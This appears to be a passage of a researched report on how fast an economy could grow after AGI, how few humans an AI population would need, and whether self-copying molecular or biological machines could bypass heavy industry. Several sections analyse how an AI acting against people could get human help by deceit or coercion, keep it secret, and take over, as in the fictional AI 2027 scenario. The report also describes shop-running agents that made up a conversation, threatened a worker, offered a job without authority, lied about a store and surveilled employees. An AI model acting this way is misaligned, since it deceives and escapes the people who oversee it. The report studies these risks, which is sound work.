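The best-supported change is to stop building offices and other things that only workers need. Combined with faster construction, this gives a growth rate of about 0.88. AI could also run ordinary factories as well as the best ones. In a typical American industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others produces about 50% more than average from the same inputs, though only part of that gap comes from things AI could improve, such as management.

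Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a tiny part of the total stock for most of its life, so it makes sense to build a cheaper one that lasts five. If robots are cheap, some older methods that use more labour and less equipment would also become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed far more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. The highest growth rate that American production methods would allow has more than halved since 1947, because companies have spent decades replacing workers with machines.

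The upper end of this range is much less certain than the lower end. Binder used engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how far builders could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those guesses. Cheap equipment that breaks often would also need more repairs, which is the work robots are worst at today.

### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates above are for an economy that already makes the mix of products that lets it grow fastest. In that mix, machinery accounts for 17% of output and construction for nearly 20%, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, compared with 1% and 5% in the American economy today. Shifting to that mix would take time because the American economy has too few machines for making machines.

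Binder models the change using 71 broad industries and keeps people's consumption at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Without construction delays, the first doubling of electricity output would take 2.4 years.

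Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, partly because people are still using most of them. If the people were gone, AI systems could take anything, but much of what was left would be houses and shops, which contain little that a factory needs.

A simpler model shows why the start takes several years. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's GDP, *Y*, into a new sector that needs no workers. The sector reinvests all its output, so its capital, *K*, grows at rate *g* in addition to the money coming in:

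d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is (*sY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1). Let *k* be the capital needed to produce $1 of output a year. The new sector produces as much as the old economy, and so doubles total output, when its capital reaches *kY*. Setting the two equal gives the time to the first doubling:

*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)/*g*

If *g* = 0.6, *k* = 3 and investors put in 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on new buildings and equipment, *T* is ln(1 + 1.8/0.13)/0.6, or 4.5 years. If they put in only 0.1%, *T* is ln(1 + 1.8/0.001)/0.6, or 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the sector soon pays for most of its own growth. The growth rate matters more. Halving *g* to 0.3 raises the two times to 6.9 and 22.7 years.

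An AI population without people would receive no outside investment, so it would have to start with whatever working industry it already controlled. If that industry were complete and a thousandth of the size of today's economy, growing to today's size at a rate of 0.6 per year would take about 11.5 years. An incomplete industry might not grow at all.

In the early years of an industrial explosion, Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and idle factories to reopen. More people might work in factories during this boom, so rising factory employment wouldn't be evidence against an explosion. A better sign of an explosion would be a group of automated plants and their suppliers making equipment worth as much as their own within a year or two, using fewer hours of human work each time.

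Output could also rise sharply before robots took over, if AI directed human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could make workers about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten. The tripling seems optimistic, since the best companies often have better equipment and customers as well as better management. All of this growth would require people to cooperate.

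### What could make growth slower

*Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who works with AI, cites two historical growth records, both far below Binder's estimates. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at its fastest, and China's electricity output by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007. At a rate of 0.59, Binder's economy would grow by 80% a year.

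South Korea and China grew more slowly mainly because they had to train workers and spend much of their output on people, whereas an automated economy could make its own workers. But both countries could also buy advanced machines from abroad, which the world's industry as a whole can't do. Nobody has seen an industrial economy grow at anything like 80%, though the comparison doesn't show that this rate is impossible.

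Binder's data also come from factories that people keep running. The model assumes that a robot directed by AI can do whatever a worker did, at a fixed cost. Growth stays fast even at ten times that cost, so slow or expensive robots are a fairly small problem. Raising the cost doesn't capture the larger problem of robots that can't finish a job, because the model still assumes that the job gets done.

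The model also treats the United States as a closed economy. It assumes that Americans could use the methods in the American tables to make everything they now import. That may be roughly right for steel, but American data don't fully describe how to make the lithography machines that come from the Netherlands.

Average growth rates can hide shortages of small but essential parts. Suppose 99% of a machine's value comes from parts whose output can double every year, and 1% comes from a special bearing whose output can double only every four years. After four years, factories can make 16 times as many of the other parts but only twice as many bearings, so they can finish only twice as many machines, even though bearings are just 1% of each machine's value. The dispute over whether chip-making equipment would limit growth is about this kind of shortage, and robots' gears raise the same problem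 on a smaller scale.

People usually solve such shortages by paying more for the scarce part, designing around it or building new factories to make it. AI could do the same, probably faster, so scarce parts seem more likely to delay the first few doublings than to keep growth slow permanently. But the delay might be long if making the part depended on skills that only a few hundred people had.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose a stock of machines could make 80% of its own value in new machines each year, after replacing those that wear out. If new machines started work immediately, the annual growth rate *g* would be 0.8. If each took *L* years to come into use, the machines starting work today would have been built by the smaller stock that existed *L* years ago, so *g* = 0.8 × *e*^(−*gL*). With a one-year delay, *g* is 0.49, and the doubling time rises from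 10 months to 17.

A delay reduces the benefit of better production methods. If the machines could make 200% of their own value each year instead of 80%, the annual growth rate would rise from 0.8 to 2 without a delay, but only from 0.49 to 0.85 with a one-year delay.

Even long delays don't bring growth close to today's rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that an average delay of two years for buildings lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.49 if equipment arrives immediately. Because builders add materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so a two-year average delay corresponds to taking four years to finish every building. The estimate of 0.59 assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These delays would be very short for chip factories but are realistic for many others.

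### Why economists' forecasts are so much lower

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. In a widely cited analysis, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this forecast assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the forecast is a poor guide to what AGI would do.

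Other skeptics expect great progress in AI but still doubt that the economy would grow so fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts a step change in the pace of science and technology, but its forecast for economic growth is orders of magnitude lower than forecasts of explosive growth.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose people spend half their money on goods and half on services they want other people to provide, such as childcare. If machines make ten times as many goods at a tenth of the price, spending on goods stays the same and GDP at current prices may hardly change, even though the economy produces ten times as much steel. Economists are right that childcare could limit GDP growth, but a machine economy needs steel and not childcare, so its growth wouldn't be limited in this way.

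In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most of the products are machines, materials and buildings that other factories buy, so consumers would not have to buy most of the output. Factory owners might keep expanding to compete with rival companies or countries.

Binder thinks slow adoption and regulation would delay this growth but not stop it. Companies might take a few years to adopt AGI, but that delay is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Governments could forbid automated factories, but any country that allowed them would become much richer within a few years, and he expects at least one to allow them. His argument is weaker for chips than for ordinary factories, because a few governments control the export of chipmaking machines and could limit growth elsewhere for some time.

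Binder's calculations also don't show whether machines will ever be able to do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since an economist who forecasts 3% growth and expects full automation to fail could accept all of Binder's arithmetic.

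### One task in 20

Binder argues that if machines could do nearly all the work, the tasks left to people would limit growth less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, 50 on each of 20 tasks. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 950 people who did them can move to the last one. With 1,000 people on that task instead of 50, the industry can produce 20 times as much, provided the machines keep up with the other 19 tasks. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, it would reach that limit after about five years. Binder expects that someone would have found a way to automate the last task by then.

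This works only if the freed workers can do the job that is left. Someone who used to load parts could probably learn to connect cables. Learning to repair a lithography machine takes much longer, and companies need experienced staff to teach it. If the last task needs a rare skill and only 100 of the 1,000 people can learn it in time, output can at most double. The remaining tasks are likely to include many that are hard to learn, because companies tend to automate the simplest and most repetitive work first.

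The argument also assumes that the workers cooperate. If people have to do one task in 20, output can reach at most 20 times today's level with all of today's workforce, and proportionally less if only some of them are still willing and able to work.

| Share of the workforce still working | Largest possible output, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 times |
| 25% | 5 times |
| 5% | The same |
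| 1% | One-fifth |
| None | None |

So a small group of people with the right skills could keep a large industry going. Losing the last of them would be much worse than losing the first 95% of workers, because a production line that needs 20 tasks done makes nothing if the machines can do only 19.

Von Neumann's model gives the same result. As QuantEcon explains, it requires that at least one process make each product the economy uses. Suppose every process needs a bearing that no machine can make. The economy can't produce next year's bearings, so it can't sustain any steady growth rate, not even zero.

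How soon production stopped would depend on the missing task. If the task were part of making every product, output would stop at once. If it were an annual repair, the factories might run for a year, and a warehouse of spare parts could keep them going longer. Meanwhile, AI systems could try to learn the task or find a way to do without it. If they failed, production would stop when the last spare part wore out, even in an industry that could have grown 20-fold with people's help.

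## How many people AI would still need

AI systems probably depend today on the work of tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them carefully. Robots and software could greatly reduce that number long before AI can do without people entirely. AI agents have already hired and instructed a few people, mostly for simple jobs, but human-run companies have provided the money and legal backing.

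### Tens of millions, or a few thousand

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the AI population. She would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. She argues that the risk changes once thousands or hundreds of people would be enough, because a small group of defectors or coerced workers could then keep the AIs going.

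Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with a few thousand people doing the rest.

Lee doubts that the number could fall so low, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. Someone has to climb a pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or move through a crawl space to connect one, and people in one town can't do such jobs everywhere. He says at one point that AI would still need tens of millions of people, and later he is unsure whether it would need millions or hundreds of millions.

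He also argues that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots. That makes sense if the remaining work needs only a body, but less so if the thousand people are specialists who know how to repair lithography machines.

Some of Lee's examples come from the needs of a whole civilisation. An AI population would still need mines, but it wouldn't need cables to people's homes, so it wouldn't have to work in most crawl spaces.

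### Three ways to count

The table uses rough, rounded totals for employment worldwide. The shares that serve AI are assumptions.

| Industry | People employed | Share serving AI | People serving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | 2 million | 25% | 500,000 |
| Data centres | 2 million | 25% | 500,000 |
| Electricity | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
| Mining | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
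| Total | 44 million | | 1.4 million |

In total, 44 million people work in these industries, which fits Cotra's guess. Only 1.4 million of them are needed for the share that serves AI, but an AI industry on its own would need more, because a mine can't run with 1% of its staff. Both totals leave out the people who make trucks and chemicals, and the farmers who feed everyone else.

A third method is to count the staff of one small but complete industry. TSMC expected its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people, and the Syama gold mine provided 1,500 jobs. Three fabs like these and 30 mines and plants the size of Syama would employ about 51,000 people, not counting the staff of power stations and equipment makers.

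ASML's 5,100 suppliers are a good test of Lee's objection. Even if robots did everything else, keeping one person on duty at each around the clock would take about five people per supplier, or about 25,000 in total. To use only 1,000 people, the AI population would have to do without most of these sites, send repair crews from one to another, or automate most of them completely. Lee's estimate of millions therefore seems too high for a small AI population with good robots, but Cotra's estimate of thousands would require many sites to run without regular human staff.

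AI also needs more people than would have to take its side. A fab technician eats food grown by farmers who may never think about AI, and most people in the table would keep working as long as someone paid them. If everyone else died, the technicians would have to grow their own food, so a thousand helpers inside a working society could do much more for an AI than a thousand survivors.

### People with cameras and earpieces

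AI systems could need fewer specialists if they supplied the expertise themselves and had people do the physical work. Cotra describes unskilled workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it.

Davidson and Hadshar describe AI-directed human labour, in which workers would carry sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch the work and advise each person in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory runs, and adjust a large project's plan as work progressed. Because this needs better software but not better robots, they expect it to come before fully automated factories.

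The table gives the basis for each factor in their estimate of a roughly tenfold rise in output.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Instructions can't supply strength or dexterity |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as average | Better equipment and staff explain part of the gap |
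| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move into manual jobs | The new workers also need tools and machines |

The first two factors overlap, since the best firms probably also employ many of the best workers. The calculation also treats output as if it depended only on labour. If doubling the amount of labour, with the same machines, raises output by only about 50%, the first and third factors fall from 2 to 1.5, and the total gain is about 7 instead of 12. If better management also raises output by only 50%, the total is between 3 and 4.

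The first two factors would reduce the number of people AI needs, but the third would increase it. If the first two made each worker six times as productive, about 7 million people could do the work of the 44 million in the table. That would be a large reduction, but 7 million is still far more than a few thousand.

The bigger effect might be on who can do the work. If an AI can talk anyone with steady hands through replacing a pump seal, it doesn't need the few people who already know how.

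A little evidence suggests that AI advice helps beginners work with machines. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a robot dog perform tasks. The team with access to Claude got more done, and did it faster, than the team with only the internet. But this was a single comparison, and a robot dog is far simpler than a chip factory.

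### An AI shopkeeper and its staff

The longest-running experiments in AI management began in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a version of Claude run a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office as a shop. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. When it needed something moved, it sent a message asking for help, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

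Claudius lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. It also invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find someone else to do the restocking.

By the end of the year, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

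Andon Labs then moved to larger businesses. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that an AI agent at the company's Swedish café posted job advertisements, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. In San Francisco, an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop, Andon Market. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay.

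Luna's record as a manager is mixed. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. One worker told Pirate Wires the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

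Luna also needed help to dismiss an employee. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs gave it further guidance. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can recruit people for ordinary jobs, but weaker evidence that it can direct difficult physical work, because shop staff and baristas already know how to stack shelves and make coffee.

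### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. RentAHuman says it has more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that someone signed up.

Most of the customers seem to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, and found 72 that were labelled as having an AI agent or bot as the customer. Users or the platform supplied the labels, so they may be wrong. Nearly half the listings asked for physical action, and more than half were already cancelled.

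Mehta and Deshkumar, in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), instead counted the listings that came through channels built for software rather than the ordinary website, and found 99 out of 303 in February. A person can use those channels too, and an AI can use the website, so the count doesn't show how many tasks an AI chose by itself.

Those 303 listings drew about 51,000 applications for 12,049 places, but only 295 places appear to have been filled. The median pay was $25 a person. Plenty of people were willing to work, at least for small online jobs, but the site had shown little ability to get finished work from them.

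Reports from workers and customers are consistent with this. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes an artist who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying an AI had hired them, though the artist had placed the advertisement himself. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that none of four people who had offered their services on the site had received a task from an AI. In *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), an Ars Technica reporter describes earning nothing.

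More demanding trials have begun. The company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, mentions a laundromat managed by AI. A laundromat would be a better test than a person with a sign, because its machines break down and somebody has to fix them.

### Willing, paid, deceived or coerced

Nearly everyone who keeps AI running today does it willingly and for pay. An AI acting against people's wishes might also have to rely on deception or threats. The ratings below are judgements, since there is almost no direct evidence.

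| Kind of help | Possible scale | Secrecy | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing, unpaid | Small, unless the cause is popular | Good in a small group | High until people change their minds |
| Paid | Millions | Poor for large projects, which leave records | High while the money arrives and is worth something |
| Deceived | Large, if each person sees only a small part | Lasts until someone works out the purpose | High at first, but could collapse suddenly |
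| Coerced | Probably small | Poor, because victims have reason to seek help | Low, especially for skilled work that is easy to sabotage |

An AI that pays people for work can also deceive them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 from the software channels. Workers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI had hired them, and they saw only the task, not its purpose.

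An employer that can't visit the site also has to check the work remotely. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings asked for photos as proof and 31% asked workers to prove their identity. A photo can show that a sign is in the right place, but not that a technician tightened a bolt correctly. Checking a repair properly takes sensors or a second person, which adds to the people involved and the records they leave.

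Secrecy becomes much harder as the group grows. Suppose each person who knows the truth has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 people, there is about a 10% chance that somebody reports it. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 a report is almost certain. So if AI needed a thousand people, it probably couldn't tell them all the truth and keep it secret for long. It would have to operate openly or make most of them believe they were doing ordinary work.

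### How AI gets its robot industry in AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of how AI might escape human control, describes the open route. By mid-2028 a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 advises the American government and has almost complete freedom to act. It persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. To arm themselves faster, both countries set up special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan the economy.

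Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and shares in the companies. Agent-5 manages every detail of building the factories, instructing the workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month.

The factories in this story are public, and governments, investors and workers all support them. The AI hides only its aims, though Planned Obsolescence suggests that it may get some of its help in secret. In the table's terms, its workers are willing, paid and deceived about the project's purpose.

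Some of these steps have good precedents. People travel for well-paid construction work, as the 7,000 workers a day at the Abilene data centre show. Governments have converted factories quickly in wartime, the comparison AI 2027 uses.

The speed has much less support. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If most of them were humanoids, production would have to grow about ninefold every year from the 16,000 made in 2025. The fastest of the six wartime examples collected by Denain and Rivière grew less than fivefold a year. However, the scenario's factories make various kinds of robot, some of them easier to build than humanoids, and the scenario assumes that superintelligent AI designs the robots and runs the whole effort. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that sceptics expect regulations and the time needed to build factories to slow automation. The special zones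 would remove many of the regulations, but factories would still take time to build.

There is only small-scale evidence that AI can direct the workers. Luna has managed a few shop workers, whereas Agent-5 manages huge numbers of newcomers building factories to untried designs. An error in its instructions could ruin a production line, and few people would have the experience to spot it.

The scenario also requires robots to replace these workers very quickly. In it, people realise during 2029 that they are obsolete, and only a few niche industries still sell anything to the robot economy. So robots would have to learn nearly all the remaining jobs in about a year, from relining copper mills to repairing lithography machines. The shop experiments and RentAHuman provide no evidence about whether robots could do this.

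## Biological and molecular machines as a way around heavy industry

Even an AI population that needed only one small chip factory would need mines, refineries and chemical plants to supply it. Bacteria reproduce without any of these, because each cell contains all the machinery for making another. Some kinds double in number within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Some writers on AI therefore expect a very capable AI to skip most heavy industry and build tiny machines or engineered organisms that multiply in the same way.

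Nobody is close to building such a machine. In 2026 a Canadian company placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface, which critics had thought might be impossible. Its largest carbon pattern contained only 18 carbon atoms. Living things copy themselves, but none that multiply within hours or days can follow instructions to build a pump or a processor.

### Drexler's molecular factories

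In *Nanosystems* (1992), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular-scale factories. Their machines would carry small groups of atoms to exact positions and press them together until they bonded, a process called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists choose conditions that favour the reaction they want. A factory that could perform mechanosynthesis with enough kinds of atoms could build very complicated objects, including another factory.

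If biological or molecular machines worked, closure would be much easier than for the lunar factory, because one family of machines could make nearly every part from a few common elements. Small machines could also copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar explain that small objects have more surface for their weight, so they can take in materials more quickly. A cube one-tenth as wide has ten times as much surface per gram. This advantage shrinks when the machines pile up, because materials reach those in the middle more slowly and heat is harder to remove.

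Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects a superintelligence to use this technology. In his scenario, it first designs machines made of proteins, then uses them to build tougher ones that run on sunlight and use elements from the air. He argues that evolution never produced the tougher kind because it works by small changes to proteins, and weak forces hold much of a protein's folded shape together. A designer could use strong bonds throughout, as in diamond. But flexibility helps proteins function, so a stiffer machine wouldn't be better at everything.

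*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists reasons an AI acting against people might prefer molecular machines to an ordinary robot industry. Molecular machines could spread unnoticed, would need no human workers and might provide better computers than chips do. People would see a robot industry long before it was complete, and could attack its data centres or cut off their power.

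Cotra calls biological and molecular machines a second route to self-sufficiency, separate from progress in humanoid robots. In her debate with Lee, she imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to justify giving this route a very low probability. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside such machines, which would remove the need for chips.

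### Engineered animals as workers

A less exotic proposal is to use engineered animals as workers. AI would design insects that breed quickly on cheap feed, then turn their cells into much larger animals, somewhat as metamorphosis turns a caterpillar into a butterfly. AI systems on ordinary computers would remotely control the large animals to build mines and factories. Supporters think this is more likely to work than Drexler's machines because animals already exist.

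In theory, a kilogram of insects that doubled every two days would grow to a million tonnes in 60 days. But if half the weight of the feed turned into insect, the last doubling would take a million tonnes of feed in two days, or 40,000 truckloads. Producing and delivering that much feed would require farms, roads and trucks, which are the kind of industry the insects were meant to replace.

Turning insects into large workers is a bigger problem. Metamorphosis rearranges one animal's body, and no known animal forms by merging millions of others. Large, capable animals also tend to breed slowly.

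Engineered animals could replace some of the robots in a self-sufficient industry, but the AI would still need chip factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* says that AI computation can't move into organisms. That may be too strong, since brains show that living tissue can compute, but nobody yet knows how to load a trained model into it.

### How fast living things multiply

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots could eventually double.

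| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Drawback as a model for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | Hours | Very simple, with no brain |
| Fruit flies | Days | Weak, with little ability to learn or follow instructions |
| Rats | About six weeks | Slower, though stronger and more capable |

The fruit fly figure assumes warm conditions, in which a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could become about 202 adults in eight days, which is nearly seven doublings. From these examples, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots, compared with a year or two for fully automated factories using today's methods.

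They also extend trends in manufacturing costs until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Depending on the trend, the doubling time ranges from a few days to less than a second. That range is too wide to be very useful, so their estimate is based mainly on the organisms.

The organisms show that physics allows something complicated to copy itself in days from common materials, but not that a machine able to build other machines could do the same. A fruit fly makes only eggs, and as Davidson and Hadshar point out, there is no programming language to tell it to make anything else. A useful worker would also have to spend time and material on other products. If it devoted only a tenth of its output to copying itself, a doubling time of two days would become 20 days.

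Organisms that reproduce quickly also evolve quickly. Suppose engineered bacteria double every hour, and one in a million has a mutation that makes it stop working for the AI and multiply 10% faster. If food didn't run out, the mutants would make up half the population in a little over eight days. An AI would need a way to prevent or remove them, and that would slow growth or add equipment.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts the fruit fly as proof that physical things can double very quickly, but calls it weak evidence about AI because anyone who wants a slower estimate can choose a slower-breeding animal. The biological figures don't set a firm limit on speed either, since evolution wouldn't necessarily have produced the fastest possible design.

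### Simulations of diamond

Drexler's followers spent years trying to turn his idea into a working machine. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes these efforts. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas, one of the designers of the lunar factory, and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build a nanofactory, mainly from diamond-like carbon. They planned to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

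Nearly all the work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair has to stay attached to the tool on the way to the diamond, then detach when the tool pulls away. In the simulation, the pair failed to detach four times out of five. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the tool worked every time, a result titotal finds hard to believe.

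Simulations can disagree like this because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for so many atoms. Researchers have to use approximations, and a good simulation can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. AI can speed up some of these calculations, but researchers still need an experiment to find out which approximation was right.

The collaboration's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, ran into a problem the simulations hadn't covered. After ten months it had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface, so it couldn't have told whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare and image.

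In 2023 titotal judged the field "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Supporters' earlier forecasts had been far too optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

### Placing atoms on silicon

The field has since revived. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought Nanofactory Corporation in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on the company's recent papers.

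CBN's researchers use specially designed molecules as tools, each carrying two carbon atoms. They bring a silicon surface down onto a molecule until the carbon bonds to the silicon, then pull the surface away, which breaks the carbon off the molecule and leaves it on the surface. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) report how often each step of a four-step sequence worked.

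| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At those rates, all four steps would succeed about 70% of the time, which is impressive for single atoms but far too low for a machine. Without error correction, even if each step worked 97% of the time, 100 steps in a row would succeed only about one time in 20.

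A second paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better tools can make the steps much more reliable. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers changed one atom in the tool's core and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They also used it to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step, a simple form of error correction.

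These results bear on an old dispute between Drexler and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that a molecular tool's "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and too sticky to release the one they held. A passage in *grey goo is unlikely* makes the objection that controlling the atoms would take "something very much like an enzyme". *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, concludes that the experiments substantially support Drexler. That seems right for the handful of reactions tested, which show that a fairly small, rigid molecule can carry carbon to a chosen place and release it there.

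These results don't show that such tools could build a factory. Each CBN tool delivers its carbon once, and the researchers then move to a fresh molecule. The carbon experiments took place in a vacuum at about −269°C, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at −196°C. Speed is another obstacle. A typical bacterium contains roughly 10 billion carbon atoms, so a single tool placing two a second would need about 160 years to place that many. Bacteria do it in hours because thousands of molecular machines work inside each cell at once.

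In *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, an older IEEE Spectrum article, Moriarty doubted that anyone could scale up mechanosynthesis to make large objects from any chosen material. An AI population would need only a few materials, though, if those could form both working computers and the machines that make them.

### Would laboratory work hold AI back?

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He put the chance of something like a nanofactory at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, and the chance that it would use diamond-like carbon at 5%. Yudkowsky endorsed a similar distinction and now prefers the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, which does not specify the material.

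The two sides disagree more about how long it would take than about what is possible. titotal is over 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria could exist, but expects experiments to limit progress. An AI would have to rely on people working at human speed or build a specialised automated laboratory, which titotal expects to take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people following an AI's instructions could work faster than they do today, and that an AI with a country's cooperation might have its laboratory in a year or two.

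Suppose developing a nanofactory needs 200 rounds of experiments, each of which takes a week and depends on the last. The work would take almost four years, however quickly the AI thinks. An AI that learned enough from each round to need only 50 would finish in about a year. So intelligence could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how many rounds a nanofactory would need.

Automated laboratories have made some rounds of experiments faster. In 2025 an AI system called Robin, from the American non-profit FutureHouse, proposed an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin chose the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 recipes for producing a protein and cut the production cost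 by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

That task suited automation because each test was small, cheap and similar to the others. Atomic construction is much slower to test. Cowie and colleagues' success rates come from only 351 attempts. It also needs custom-made instruments, and an AI couldn't use molecular machines to build them until it had invented those machines. So, at least at first, this route depends on the same suppliers and technicians as any other advanced research.

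Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might require a new approach that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers can't make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Similarly, living cells may show that something is possible without giving much help in making it.

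### What would count as progress

Researchers can do some useful work without a laboratory. Epoch AI wants them to choose a technology, state what AI they assume, and estimate how long that AI would need to develop it. It gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked a successful prediction and that failed ones may be much more common. It knows of only one public study of this kind with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's design for cheap solar film.

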